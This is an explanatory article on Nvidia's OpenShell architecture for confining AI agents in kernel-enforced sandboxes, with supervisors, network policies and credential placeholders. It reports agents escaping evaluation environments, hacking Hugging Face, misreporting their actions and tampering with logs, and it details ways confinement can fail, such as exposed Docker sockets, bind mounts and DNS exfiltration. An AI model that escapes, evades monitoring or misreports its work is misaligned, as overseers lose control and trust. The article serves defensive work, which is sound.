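# Nvidia's OpenShell Reference Architecture for running AI agents securely

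## What Nvidia announced and the problem it addresses

The OpenShell Reference Architecture is a published design for running AI agents under enforced limits. An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line, files, web services and other agents. Nvidia, the American chip maker, announced the design on 21 October 2026 at its GTC Berlin technology conference. The design combines three kinds of Nvidia hardware with two programs: OpenShell, which is open source and restricts what an agent can reach, and Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate processor and can cut them off.

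### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software called a harness, which keeps the model's memory, runs its loop and carries out its actions. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a company's payroll software fails one of its tests. The harness sends the model the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model responds with a tool call, which is short structured text specifying one action for the harness to carry out, in this case running the failing test. The harness runs the test, adds the error message to the record and sends the full record back to the model. Later tool calls might open a file, search the web for the error message, or change a line of code and rerun the test. The loop continues until the model responds without a tool call or something outside the loop stops it.

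All of the model's actions therefore pass through the harness, which is an ordinary program, so an engineer can limit what it does without understanding how the model works. Engineers usually do this with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent and everything it starts must run. If the sandbox contains a copy of the payroll code but no connection to the payroll database, a request for the database returns an error, whatever led the model to make it.

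OpenShell creates such sandboxes and enforces written policies on them. According to Nvidia's product page, the controls operate in the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs access files and the network. They still apply when the agent runs code it has just written or launches other programs.

### Why hours of unsupervised work are hard to secure

A chatbot can produce bad text, but a person usually reads it before anything happens. An ordinary program acts without anyone reviewing its output first, but its developers fixed its steps in advance, so a security team can inspect the code, list the files and servers it needs, and block the rest. Neither safeguard works well for agents. *Run Autonomous, Self-Evolving Agents More Safely with NVIDIA OpenShell*, an early Nvidia post on the software, describes agents that take a goal, work out how to reach it and keep running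 without the user. The model chooses each step based on the last one, so nobody can list in advance everything such an agent will need.

The risk grows the longer an agent runs. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (Nvidia, 2026) describes this as "compounding risk", because an agent that works for hours may bring in outside code, write tools of its own, ask for wider permissions and reach further into the systems it runs on. Part of the increase comes simply from taking more actions. If, for illustration, each action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* actions would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten actions and 63% for a thousand.

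Real actions are not independent, and that is probably the larger problem. A program the agent downloads in the first hour is still on the machine in the fifth. A privilege an administrator grants for one step may remain for all later ones, so a mistake late in the run can affect more than the same mistake at the start. Requiring a person to approve every tool call would catch some of these problems, but someone who must approve a thousand calls either gives up most of the time the agent was supposed to save or starts approving without reading.

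Developers can also train models to behave better, but Nvidia does not want security to depend on that. Nvidia writes that "an agent cannot govern itself" because agents pursue goals and may not put safety first while doing so. OpenShell therefore treats every agent as untrusted for as long as it runs. This assumption covers malicious models, as well as models that have misread their instructions or picked up hostile ones from a web page.

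### The incidents behind the design

Nvidia said it acted in response to a series of escapes by AI agents. In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, Nvidia (2026) wrote on 28 September that several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, had recently reported agents breaking out of their evaluation environments and reaching systems that should have been closed to them. Some of the agents had also misreported what they did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR examined the incident in a report the following month.

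The company attributes the breakouts to a combination of tools, time, ambiguous instructions and a wish for agents to think "outside the box", rather than to any single new capability. If that diagnosis is right, the problem could also arise in businesses, since one that gives an agent a long task, a loosely worded request and wide access to its systems creates most of the same conditions. The incidents are weaker evidence about how often this will happen in a business, because a cybersecurity evaluation gives a model more reason to look for weaknesses in computer systems than a request to reconcile invoices would. The reports do show that the labs' confinement could fail, even though the labs know more about their agents than most customers will.

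At the September launch, Nvidia said its platform could have prevented the Hugging Face hack, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue*. For that to be true, OpenAI would have had to run the evaluation inside the platform, with a policy that blocked the route the agents took.

The reports had also started a debate about whether AI companies should slow the development of agents. Nvidia acknowledged the debate and called for faster work on safety, in collaboration with the labs. It has a commercial interest in this position because its proposed remedy runs on hardware it sells, and a slowdown would presumably reduce its sales.

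Nvidia explains its remedy by comparing agents to web pages in the 1990s, which could run code on a visitor's machine, steal information or install a virus. Browser makers put each page in its own sandbox, the browser tab, rather than relying on web developers to promise good behavior. The sandbox kept a hostile page from infecting the rest of the computer. Nvidia credits this layer of trust with making online commerce possible.

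The comparison explains why the controls should sit outside the agent, but it fits less well when it comes to how much access an agent needs. A web page can do most of its work without reading the visitor's files, whereas an agent is useful largely because it can read files, query the company's services and change things. An agent's sandbox therefore has to allow much more access than a browser tab does, and somebody has to decide what to allow.

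### From OpenShell to the Berlin design

Nvidia released the parts of the architecture over about seven months. *NVIDIA Launches OpenShell Runtime for Safer Autonomous AI Agents* (Ellis, 2026) dates the release of OpenShell to 16 March 2026, at GTC. OpenShell was part of the Nvidia Agent Toolkit and came out alongside NemoClaw, a reference stack for assistants that run continuously. It already applied its controls in the infrastructure, outside both the model and the application, so that an agent could not override them, according to Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents*. Nvidia's introductory post, *How Autonomous AI Agents Become Secure by Design With NVIDIA OpenShell*, described the software as being in "early preview".

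The Open Agent Safety Platform followed on 28 September. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as combining runtime controls with hardware monitoring. OpenShell, now running on Nvidia's Vera CPUs, provides the runtime controls. Sentry provides the monitoring and runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a processor on the network card with its own cores, memory and operating system, separate from the host computer. Sentry can therefore keep monitoring an agent even if the agent has taken over the host. Engineers call this arrangement out-of-band monitoring.

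Nvidia set out five principles for the September platform:

- An organization should be able to verify its policies.
- Enforcement should be out of band.
- The operator should control the path between the agent and the model.
- An agent's authority should grow with the visibility of its reasoning.
- Labs, enterprises and hardware providers should share responsibility for safety.

Nvidia cannot supply the last two alone. The company that provides a model largely determines how much of the model's reasoning outsiders can see, and shared responsibility depends on customers writing sensible policies.

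The Berlin announcement came just over three weeks later. Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, quotes the summary that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave of it: "agents can think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField." Each verb stands for one part of the hardware:

- **Think on Rubin.** The AI models run on Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack system that combines Nvidia's Rubin graphics processors (GPUs) with its Vera CPUs.
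- **Act on Vera.** The harnesses, the tools they call and OpenShell itself run on Vera CPUs.
- **Be governed on BlueField.** Sentry runs on BlueField-4 cards, where it monitors the agents and can quarantine one that tries to leave its boundary.

Both safety components, OpenShell and Sentry, were thus on the market or announced before Berlin. In October, Nvidia mainly added the rest of the system around them. The September reference design paired OpenShell on Vera with Sentry on BlueField-4, while the October one also includes the Vera Rubin machines that run the models. Gibson describes the result as an extension of OpenShell into "full-stack, industrial-scale infrastructure". Part of this extension was not new, because the September post had already described how BlueField-4 cards would sit inside Vera Rubin installations, on the only path from an agent's computer to the model.

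The October design also covers places other than large data centers. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists support for three smaller Nvidia systems, RTX Spark, DGX Spark and DGX Station, that can run agents locally in a shop, hospital or factory. Gibson reports that Nvidia is also working with model developers to use OpenShell in advanced model research. That work is closer to the setting where the escapes took place.

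On 10 November, Barkley (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that Nvidia was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation. The companies that build OpenShell into their products are to govern it there. The project enters at the foundation's "Sandbox" level, which is for young projects and is unrelated to the sandboxes that hold agents.

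On 1 December, at GTC Washington, Nvidia added products around the architecture that are meant to make agents work better and faster. Its release, *NVIDIA and US Technology Leaders Make Agents Faster and Safer*, introduced Nvidia-verified agent skills, which teach agents to use specialized tools such as CUDA-X, Nvidia's family of accelerated software libraries. Nvidia says agents are 60% more accurate with these skills, but the release's summary gives no baseline. Nvidia also says a new machine, the Vera RTX PRO Server, runs CUDA-X tools up to 200 times faster than servers that have only x86 CPUs (the standard type from Intel and AMD).

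The Washington release also lists American companies that have adopted OpenShell and mentions the Groq 3 LPX, a platform on which security companies can run models that classify and govern what agents do. Nvidia reports that those models run up to 20 times faster on it than on "existing systems", which the summary does not identify.

### What a customer gets

A reference architecture is a published design that specifies which hardware and software to combine, and how, for others to build and sell. Customers get the public OpenShell source code, documentation that includes a guide called the Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design, and a list of hardware to buy from a manufacturer or rent from a cloud provider. They can't order the whole system as a single product. According to Gibson, the design runs on Linux and on Kubernetes, the open-source system for managing applications across many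 machines, in versions from Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat. It also runs on Windows, through Microsoft's Execution Containers, and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The protection depends on how many of the listed parts a customer adopts. OpenShell can run in a cloud, in a company's own data center or on a local computer, so a company can adopt it without buying the rest. It would then have sandboxes and policies but not Sentry's independent monitoring from separate hardware, which requires a BlueField-4.

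Nvidia said on 21 October that the architecture was available now, as Pogorelec reported. That is a modest claim for a design and open-source code, since OpenShell had been public since March and anyone could read the deployment guide. The hardware and integrations had separate schedules. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026) reports that Oracle made Vera Rubin NVL72 systems and Vera CPUs generally available on its cloud on 27 October, six days after the Berlin announcement. On launch day, security vendors were still integrating support into their products, and the banks that Pogorelec names, BBVA and Santander, were "exploring" the design.

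The French trade publication LeMagIT took a similarly mixed view two days after the launch. *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) presents the architecture as a way to simplify deploying OpenShell in companies, and welcomes its familiar building blocks. Microsoft and Red Hat had each published details of templates for their own products. However, the cost and the effort of managing the system looked considerable.

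## How OpenShell isolates an agent

OpenShell uses the Linux kernel to limit what an agent can do inside its sandbox, and the sandbox's only connection leads to a separate program that checks each request before it goes any further.

The user deals only with the gateway, which creates and ends sandboxes. The gateway works through a compute driver, an adapter for the platform the customer already runs software on, such as Docker or Kubernetes. A supervisor checks the agent's outbound requests and handles its credentials. Inside the sandbox, a small program starts the agent and forwards its network requests to the supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) calls this program the broker. Nvidia calls it the sandbox, which is also its name for the whole environment.

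### Starting an agent

Suppose the programmer wants Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate the failing payroll test. Nvidia's June 2026 documentation gives the command as `openshell sandbox create -- claude`. The gateway checks who the user is, records the new sandbox and tells the compute driver to build it. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the driver in the current version creates one environment for the agent and another for the supervisor. It sets up a private channel between them and blocks every other network path on the agent's side.

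The broker launches the agent as its own child process only after the supervisor has connected and confirmed that the boundary is in place. Without this wait, an agent could open a connection before the checks began and perhaps keep using it afterward. Nvidia's *About Sandboxes*, from the early documentation, lists the phases a user sees as "Provisioning" and "Ready", with "Error" for a sandbox that fails during setup.

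The supervisor must prove its identity to the broker with a token that the gateway has signed for that one sandbox. The broker holds only the gateway's public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them, so an agent that read everything in the broker's memory still could not pose as the supervisor. Restarting a sandbox creates new tokens and invalidates the old ones.

### Limits in the Linux kernel

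To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, which the kernel can deny.

The most basic restriction is the user identity the agent runs under. Every Linux process belongs to a user, and the kernel uses that identity to decide which files the process may open and which other processes it may stop. The user called root passes nearly all of these checks. Linux also divides root's powers into separate permissions called capabilities, so a program can be allowed to reconfigure the network, for instance, without getting root's other powers. OpenShell runs everything on the agent's side under one non-root identity with no capabilities. It also prevents the agent from gaining root's powers through tools such as `sudo`, which normally let an ordinary user run a command as root. Earlier releases did this with a kernel flag that prevents a process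 from gaining privileges by launching another program.

An ordinary user can still read many files, often including its own passwords and the source code of unrelated projects. Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting processes by file path, narrows this access. A process gives the kernel a list of files and directories with the operations it will need on each, and the kernel then blocks all other operations on files. The process can tighten the list later but cannot loosen it. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, which covers earlier releases, gives the default list. An agent could read system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc`, and could read and write in `/sandbox`, its working directory, and `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. The payroll agent could therefore edit its copy of the code but could not replace system programs with doctored versions.

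Those releases had a weak default, however. If the Linux kernel was older than version 5.13, which introduced Landlock, OpenShell would start the agent without the file restrictions and record a high-severity warning. The same could happen if OpenShell failed to open the paths on the list. The agent could then open any file that its user identity allowed. Operators could choose a stricter setting, `hard_requirement`, which prevented the sandbox from starting in these cases. Nvidia recommended it wherever a gap would be unacceptable, which presumably includes most companies with sensitive data. The lenient setting suited developers who wanted the software to run on any machine.

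Landlock restricts access to files, while seccomp, an older Linux feature, restricts system calls. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before each system call. It can let the call proceed, make it fail, or pause it and notify another process. The filter can read the call's number and raw arguments, but it can't read a file name, because the argument holds only the memory address where the name begins. OpenShell therefore cannot use seccomp filters alone to protect particular files.

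The filter in earlier releases blocked 21 system calls outright and several more in particular forms. Some, such as `ptrace`, let one process inspect or control another. Others, such as `mount` and `pivot_root`, rearrange the file tree that a process sees and are often used in container escapes. The filter also blocked `io_uring_setup`, which creates a queue of operations for the kernel to carry out. A program can queue operations without making a separate system call for each one, so a system call filter would miss them.

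Another blocked call, `bpf`, loads small programs into the kernel. Linux's verifier is supposed to reject unsafe ones, but Abdollahi and colleagues cite research that found logic bugs in it. An agent that cannot call `bpf` has no direct way to exploit such bugs, but it can still try the hundreds of system calls that the filter must permit for ordinary programs to work.

The order of the restrictions matters because each removes something that the setup needs. In the earlier design, the supervisor first put the agent's process into an isolated network, which requires privileges. It then dropped those privileges by changing user, turned off the memory snapshots that Linux can save when a program crashes, applied Landlock, and finally applied the main seccomp filter. Landlock had to come after the change of user because changing user involves reading lists of users and groups in `/etc`, and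 Landlock restricts access to those lists.

The limits also cover code the agent writes. When one process starts another, Linux copies the parent and then usually loads a new program into the copy. The copy keeps the parent's identity, Landlock rules and seccomp filters, even after the new program loads. If the payroll agent writes and runs a Python script, the script and anything it starts have the agent's limits, so OpenShell does not have to recognize the script or judge whether it is dangerous.

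Only processes descended from the agent inherit its limits, though, so the limits do not cover work that the agent gets another program to do. If a sandbox contained the control socket of the host's Docker service, the file through which programs send Docker commands, the agent could have Docker start a new container with access to the whole disk. Because Docker would start the container, not the agent, none of the agent's limits would apply to it. The inherited limits therefore hold only if the sandbox exposes no unrestricted service that accepts commands.

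### The one route out

Under Docker, OpenShell turns networking off for the agent's container. The container has its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces, none of which connects to anything outside the container. The channel to the supervisor still works because it is a Unix socket, which connects processes on the same machine without a network.

Ordinary programs expect to find a network, and OpenShell has to serve them without modifying them. It uses seccomp's ability to pause a call. When the payroll agent's web tool tries to search for an error message, the following happens:

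1. The tool makes a system call to look up a domain name or open a TCP connection, the usual kind of internet connection.
2. The seccomp filter pauses the call, and the kernel notifies the broker.
3. The broker identifies the calling program from the kernel's own records, rather than from any name the program supplies.
4. The broker sends the request through the private channel to the supervisor.
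5. The supervisor compares the request with the policy and adds any credentials that the policy permits.
6. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it and relays the data in both directions.

Name lookups go through the broker because they can leak information. Each lookup sends text to an outside server, so an agent with unrestricted lookups could smuggle out a database by encoding it in a long series of invented names. Programs can't bypass the broker because the outer fence blocks every other path. The fence also blocks direct connections to the gateway and other private addresses on the company's network, which are often less protected than machines that face the internet.

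Each TCP connection has its own stream inside the channel, with its own flow control, so a slow download cannot hold up name lookups or the commands that control the agent's processes. An agent therefore cannot delay a command to stop by saturating one of its connections.

A tutorial in the June documentation demonstrates a blocked request. The user creates a sandbox with no network policy and runs `curl`, a command-line program for fetching web pages, on a GitHub address. The request fails with error code 403. OpenShell logs the denial on the host, including the destination (`api.github.com`, port 443), the program that made the request (`/usr/bin/curl`) and the reason ("no matching network policy"). An agent in the same position would see only a failed command, and could try something else.

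If the supervisor crashes or loses its connection, the broker freezes the agent. If the supervisor doesn't reconnect within a limited time, the compute driver ends the sandbox. Engineers call this failing closed, because a fault leads to less access. However, a fault in the supervisor can also destroy hours of work. An earlier copy of Nvidia's *Architecture* stated that only the original supervisor process could resume a frozen agent. Nvidia has since relaxed this rule for Kubernetes systems that share a pool of supervisors, where a replacement can take over only if it has a signed grant from the gateway for that particular run.

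### Logs and shutdown

The supervisor sends its logs to the gateway while the agent works, so they remain available if the sandbox is lost. An operator can also collect traces, which are step-by-step records that the agent's own software produces in the standard OpenTelemetry format. The software sends them to a reserved address, where the supervisor labels them with the sandbox's identity and forwards them to the operator's collector without exposing the collector's address to the agent.

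The supervisor's log of network requests is more trustworthy than the traces because the supervisor writes it outside the agent's side of the boundary. Traces begin on the agent's side, so an agent could omit or invent steps. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

When the programmer deletes the sandbox, OpenShell stops every process in it and purges the credentials it had supplied. The gateway renews a supervisor's tokens only while the sandbox exists, so a stray supervisor also loses its access. Deletion does not reverse anything the agent did elsewhere, such as pushing a faulty change to GitHub.

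OpenShell fixes a sandbox's file and process restrictions when it creates the sandbox, so operators have to recreate it to change them. Network rules can change while the agent is running. Fixing the other restrictions at creation suits how the kernel mechanisms work, since a process under Landlock cannot regain access to a path it has given up.

### Moving the supervisor out of the sandbox

The separation between agent and supervisor is fairly new. Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* describes the earlier design, in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted child process. This let the supervisor identify which program made a request and which files that program used, and behave the same way under Docker, Kubernetes or a virtual machine.

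It also ran the supervisor in the same container or virtual machine as the agent. The supervisor handled real credentials, decided which connections to allow and wrote the logs. Landlock, seccomp and the change of user separated it from the agent, but an agent that got past those limits and gained root privileges there could have read the credentials from the supervisor's memory, switched off its checks or edited its logs. As Abdollahi and colleagues argue, controls of this kind are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent.

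The old arrangement weakened other defenses too. According to a June 2026 copy of Nvidia's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, the standard Kubernetes installation ran the agent's container without a profile from AppArmor, another Linux system for restricting programs, because a profile could have stopped the supervisor from setting up its isolated network. Virtual machines then had a working network interface, and the supervisor inside the machine did most of the policy enforcement. An agent that took over the machine's operating system could probably have contacted the internet without a policy check. In the current version, the virtual machine has no network device.

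The change most likely came with OpenShell 0.1.0, in the summer or fall of 2026. Nvidia lists "new isolation primitives" among the 0.1 series' additions and links them to the description of the separate supervisor. Version 0.1.0 probably appeared after 16 July, when Nvidia moved its NemoClaw assistants to OpenShell 0.0.85, since the older series continued to at least 0.0.116. Nvidia's technical post of 21 October describes the supervisor as running "completely separate to the sandbox", although the company edited the post on 5 November.

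Abdollahi and colleagues, who adapted OpenShell for their own prototype, describe the same arrangement in their November paper: two separate environments, a broker that intercepts the agent's socket calls, and an outer barrier. Their account is useful because they worked with the software and have no obvious stake in Nvidia's description of it.

An agent that takes control of everything on its own side now gains less than before. It finds no service credentials in the broker and no key for signing tokens, and its network requests still go through a supervisor it does not control. It could still bypass the file limits, because the kernel enforces them on the agent's side. It might also corrupt the broker and make it misreport which program is requesting a connection. A rule that lets only one program contact GitHub would then stop working, but a rule that blocks all programs from contacting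 some other server would still hold.

On Kubernetes, a company can also run a shared pool of supervisors, each of which may serve several sandboxes. Each sandbox keeps its own tokens, but the shared supervisor handles them all, so a flaw in it could expose more than one agent's credentials. Giving each sandbox a dedicated supervisor would reduce this risk.

### Containers and virtual machines

How much the separate supervisor helps depends on the engine that runs the sandbox. OpenShell supports four engines on Linux, which all use the same supervisor and policy rules but differ in how they divide the machine.

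| Engine | Kernel the agent uses | Where the supervisor runs | How the engine blocks other network traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docker | The host's | In its own container | Gives the agent's container no network |
| Podman | The host's | In its own container | Gives the agent's container no network |
| Kubernetes | Normally that of the cluster machine it runs on | In its own pod or a shared pool | Applies a network policy that permits only the supervisor |
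| MicroVM | Its own | As a process on the host | Gives the virtual machine no network device |

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a private set of files, users and network interfaces. It starts quickly and uses little memory because there is no second operating system, but every container on a machine shares the same kernel. If an agent exploits a flaw to take control of that kernel, it also controls the host and all the other containers. Under Docker, the supervisor runs in one of those containers, so moving it out of the sandbox does not protect it from such an attack.

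A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. The processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's, and the agent can reach the host only through the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and a few simulated devices. A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the usual simulated hardware. An agent that takes over a microVM's kernel has defeated Landlock and seccomp, but to reach the supervisor it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device. An operator who expects an agent to attack its surroundings therefore has a strong reason to choose the microVM.

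According to the June documentation, OpenShell's gateway looked for Kubernetes first, then Podman, then Docker, and used a microVM only if an operator asked for one. The microVM ran on libkrun, a small open-source library for virtual machines. Each sandbox got a read-only disk with its software and a writable disk for its changes, which OpenShell deleted along with the sandbox. Operators could set limits on a microVM's processor and memory use, but OpenShell did not enforce them. Sandboxes that needed a GPU on Linux used QEMU, a much larger program than libkrun, which presumably gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

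Podman and Docker differ less from each other than containers do from microVMs, but the difference can matter if an agent escapes. Docker's central service usually runs as root. In the mode Nvidia documented in June, Podman runs containers as an ordinary user, so an agent that escaped through a flaw in the container software would have that user's privileges rather than root's. A flaw in the shared kernel could defeat either engine's isolation.

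Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods. Its network isolation depends on the cluster's networking software, because Kubernetes accepts a network policy even when that software does not enforce it. OpenShell requires each engine to show that the boundary is in place before the agent starts, but Nvidia notes that engines can differ in how they report this. A cautious operator would test the isolation by trying to open a forbidden connection from inside a sandbox. Kubernetes can also run a pod in a lightweight virtual machine through an open-source project called Kata Containers. The June documentation shows how to request this for a single sandbox, so a company with an existing cluster can give an agent its own kernel.

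Windows support is less developed than the Berlin announcement implied. A November copy of Nvidia's *Installation* describes native Windows support, which uses Microsoft's Execution Containers, as under development and "not production-qualified". Users have to build this version from source code. Users can instead run the Linux version inside Windows, but Nvidia calls that option experimental.

An operator can also accidentally undo the isolation with a bind mount, which makes a directory on the host appear inside the sandbox. This is a convenient way to give an agent a large project, but the agent then works on the host's own files, not a copy. Nvidia warns that bind mounts can negate OpenShell's file policy, and the Docker and Podman drivers block them unless an operator turns them on. OpenShell also rejects mounts that would cover its own files, but Nvidia says "these checks do not make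 host bind mounts safe."

Nvidia gives no measured escape rates in its comparison of the engines, so the case for microVMs rests mainly on reasoning about how much code an attacker can reach. Abdollahi and colleagues cite agents that escaped containers and others that escaped virtual machines, by exploiting misconfigurations and software bugs. These incidents show that both boundaries can fail, but not which fails more often. To find out, a tester would have to give the same agents the same time and tools in each engine, with the settings that companies actually use, and count the escapes.

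## How policies and credentials limit what an agent may do

The sandbox routes all of an agent's network requests to the supervisor, and a policy determines which ones may proceed. OpenShell denies access by default, so the policy lists what the agent may use. Whoever writes the policy must know what the task requires but doesn't have to foresee every harmful request.

### The four policy domains

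Nvidia divides OpenShell's controls into four domains.

| Domain | What the operator sets | Can it change while the agent runs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | Which directories the agent may read, and which it may also write to | No |
| Processes | Which user and group the agent runs as | No |
| Network | Which destinations the agent may contact, with which programs and requests | Yes |
| Model access | Which models handle the agent's requests | Yes |

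The kernel cannot loosen the file and process rules once the agent is running. The supervisor handles network and model requests one at a time, so it can apply a new rule to the next request. This suits long tasks, in which an agent is more likely to need a new web service than a new system directory.

An operator can add network rules with `openshell policy update` or replace the policy with `openshell policy set`. According to the June 2026 documentation, a supervisor that fails to receive an update keeps its last working configuration. The agent therefore keeps working through a brief gateway fault, but a permission the operator has just withdrawn may stay in force until the update arrives.

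### A policy for one repository

Suppose the payroll agent has traced the failing test to a function that calculates overtime. The programmer now wants the agent to read the company's payroll repository on GitHub and open a pull request, but not to reach anything else. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a colleague can review before merging.

The policy below is written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and uses the fields that Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* documented in May 2026:

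```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/dev/urandom, /etc, /lib, /proc, /usr]
  read_write: [/dev/null, /sandbox, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
  run_as_group: sandbox
network_policies:
  payroll_repo:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
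              method: GET
              path: /repos/acme/payroll/**
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /repos/acme/payroll/git/**
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /repos/acme/payroll/pulls
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

Only one program, GitHub's command-line tool `gh`, may use the network. An HTTP request has a method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something, and a path that identifies what it acts on. The first rule lets `gh` read everything in the payroll repository. The second lets it upload changes and create a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, to hold them. The third lets it open the pull request. The agent can't change the main branch because GitHub requires a different method, PATCH, to move an existing branch to new code through this part of its interface, which none of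 the rules allow.

OpenShell rejects any policy that runs the agent as root, makes the whole disk writable or permits every address ending in `.com`, but it accepts other weak settings. If a policy omits `protocol`, the supervisor checks the destination and the program but not the request. If a policy sets `enforcement` to `audit`, the supervisor logs forbidden requests but lets them through.

A policy can also use a preset instead of listing rules. The `read-only` preset permits the reading methods, and `read-write` also permits POST, PUT and PATCH. Both presets cover every path at the host unless the policy's writer narrows them. Deny rules can block particular actions, and they override anything that permits the same request. Nvidia's example gives an agent `read-write` access to GitHub but stops it from submitting reviews of pull requests, changing branch protection or editing a repository's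 rulesets. Without these deny rules, an agent whose GitHub account had enough authority could weaken the checks that people rely on to review its work.

### Three requests

The agent first reads the test file. It runs `gh`, which sends a GET request for `/repos/acme/payroll/contents/tests/test_overtime.py` to `api.github.com`. The supervisor then does the following:

1. It looks for a policy entry that covers `api.github.com` on port 443.
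2. It checks that the same entry lists the calling program, `/usr/bin/gh`.
3. It decrypts the request, because HTTPS hides the method and path from anything between the two ends of a connection.
4. It compares the method and path with the rules, and finds that the first rule permits them.
5. It inserts the real GitHub key and sends the request on to GitHub over an encrypted connection.

To decrypt the request, the supervisor has to act as the server's end of the connection, so programs in the sandbox must trust a certificate that OpenShell supplies. The supervisor can therefore read the contents of every request it inspects.

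After opening its pull request, the agent tries to merge it without waiting for a colleague. `gh` sends a PUT request for `/repos/acme/payroll/pulls/17/merge`. The destination, port and program are the same as before, but no rule permits PUT, so the supervisor refuses the request and GitHub never receives it. A firewall that checked only the destination would have allowed the merge request. It would also have allowed the agent to publish the payroll code as a gist, a snippet of text that anyone with the link can read, because GitHub accepts gists at the same host. The payroll policy blocks that request because its path, `/gists`, is not on the list.

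Finally, the agent runs `curl` to upload a file to `files.example.com`. No policy entry covers that host, so the supervisor refuses the connection without looking at the file. `curl` couldn't have sent the file to GitHub either, because the policy permits only `gh` to connect there. In an example from Nvidia, `pip`, which installs Python packages, can reach the package index but not GitHub, and the reverse is true of `gh`.

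The check on the calling program works best for programs with a narrow purpose, such as `gh`. The agent can't replace `gh` with a modified copy because it can't write to `/usr`, where `gh` is stored. But Nvidia's sample policy also lets `node` contact GitHub. `node` runs JavaScript, and the kernel identifies every script it runs as `/usr/bin/node`, including scripts the agent wrote. If a policy lists an interpreter like this, the rules on methods and paths have to provide most of the protection.

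A request's method and path don't always show what it will do. With GraphQL, a query language that GitHub also supports, programs usually send both reads and writes as POST requests to a single path. The supervisor therefore has to read the request body, where a `query` reads data and a `mutation` changes it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools, presents a similar problem because one address may offer many tools. Nvidia says on its *OpenShell* product page that the supervisor can allow reads and block writes through the same interface for HTTP, GraphQL and MCP, where the operator has configured this.

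### Credentials the agent never holds

`gh` needs a key to read a private repository on GitHub. Developers usually put such keys in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. An agent can read its own environment variables, so instructions hidden in a web page could lead it to copy a key into a message or file.

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead, such as `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN`, which `gh` puts in the request as if it were the key. The supervisor gets the real key from the gateway. According to Nvidia, it replaces the placeholder with that key only after checking both the network access and the use of the credential. The agent's attempt to merge its pull request failed the network access check, so the supervisor never added the key. If the agent copied the placeholder to another server, the recipient couldn't use it.

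The agent can still use a key that it can't read. Any request the policy permits goes out with the key's full authority, so an operator should also limit the key itself. For example, GitHub can issue keys that work for only one repository, so that a mistake in the policy's path rules would not expose the company's other private code.

Credentials usually go in a request's header, but some services expect the key in the body. OpenShell can replace placeholders in the body too, in text of up to 256 KiB, but Nvidia leaves this off by default. That seems wise for a service like GitHub. If an operator turned it on for the payroll agent, the agent could write the placeholder into the description of its pull request. The supervisor might then replace the placeholder with the real key, which the agent could read in the description.

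Placeholders protect only the credentials that the operator has registered with OpenShell. If someone saved a password in a payroll repository file that the agent may read, the agent can read the password as ordinary text. Another risk is that many cloud computers supply temporary credentials to any program that contacts a special local address. A policy can make exceptions for private network addresses, but OpenShell refuses to load a policy that makes an exception for the address range these credential services normally use.

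### Sending model requests to approved models

Requests to the model need their own control because each one contains the full record of the task. The company that runs the model therefore receives most of what the agent has read. For the payroll agent, this includes source code and might include salaries.

The agent sends its model requests to `https://inference.local`, an address that exists only inside OpenShell. The supervisor intercepts them, adds the model provider's credentials and forwards them to a model the operator has chosen, which could be a commercial model or one on the company's own machines. The operator can switch models while the agent works, for instance to an in-house model before the agent opens confidential files. Any attempt by the agent to contact another provider directly fails in the same way as the upload to `files.example.com`, unless the network policy lists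 that provider.

Routing controls which provider receives the data, but not what the provider does with it. Some providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on their own servers. If the payroll agent's model used web search, the search would start from the provider's network, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. An operator who wants the agent to reach only one repository would have to turn such tools off or choose a model without them.

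### Proving that a policy stays within a ceiling

A large company may have thousands of sandboxes with different policies, and long tasks often need new permissions partway through. OpenShell's policy prover lets a security team set a limit once on what policies may allow, then checks each policy against it.

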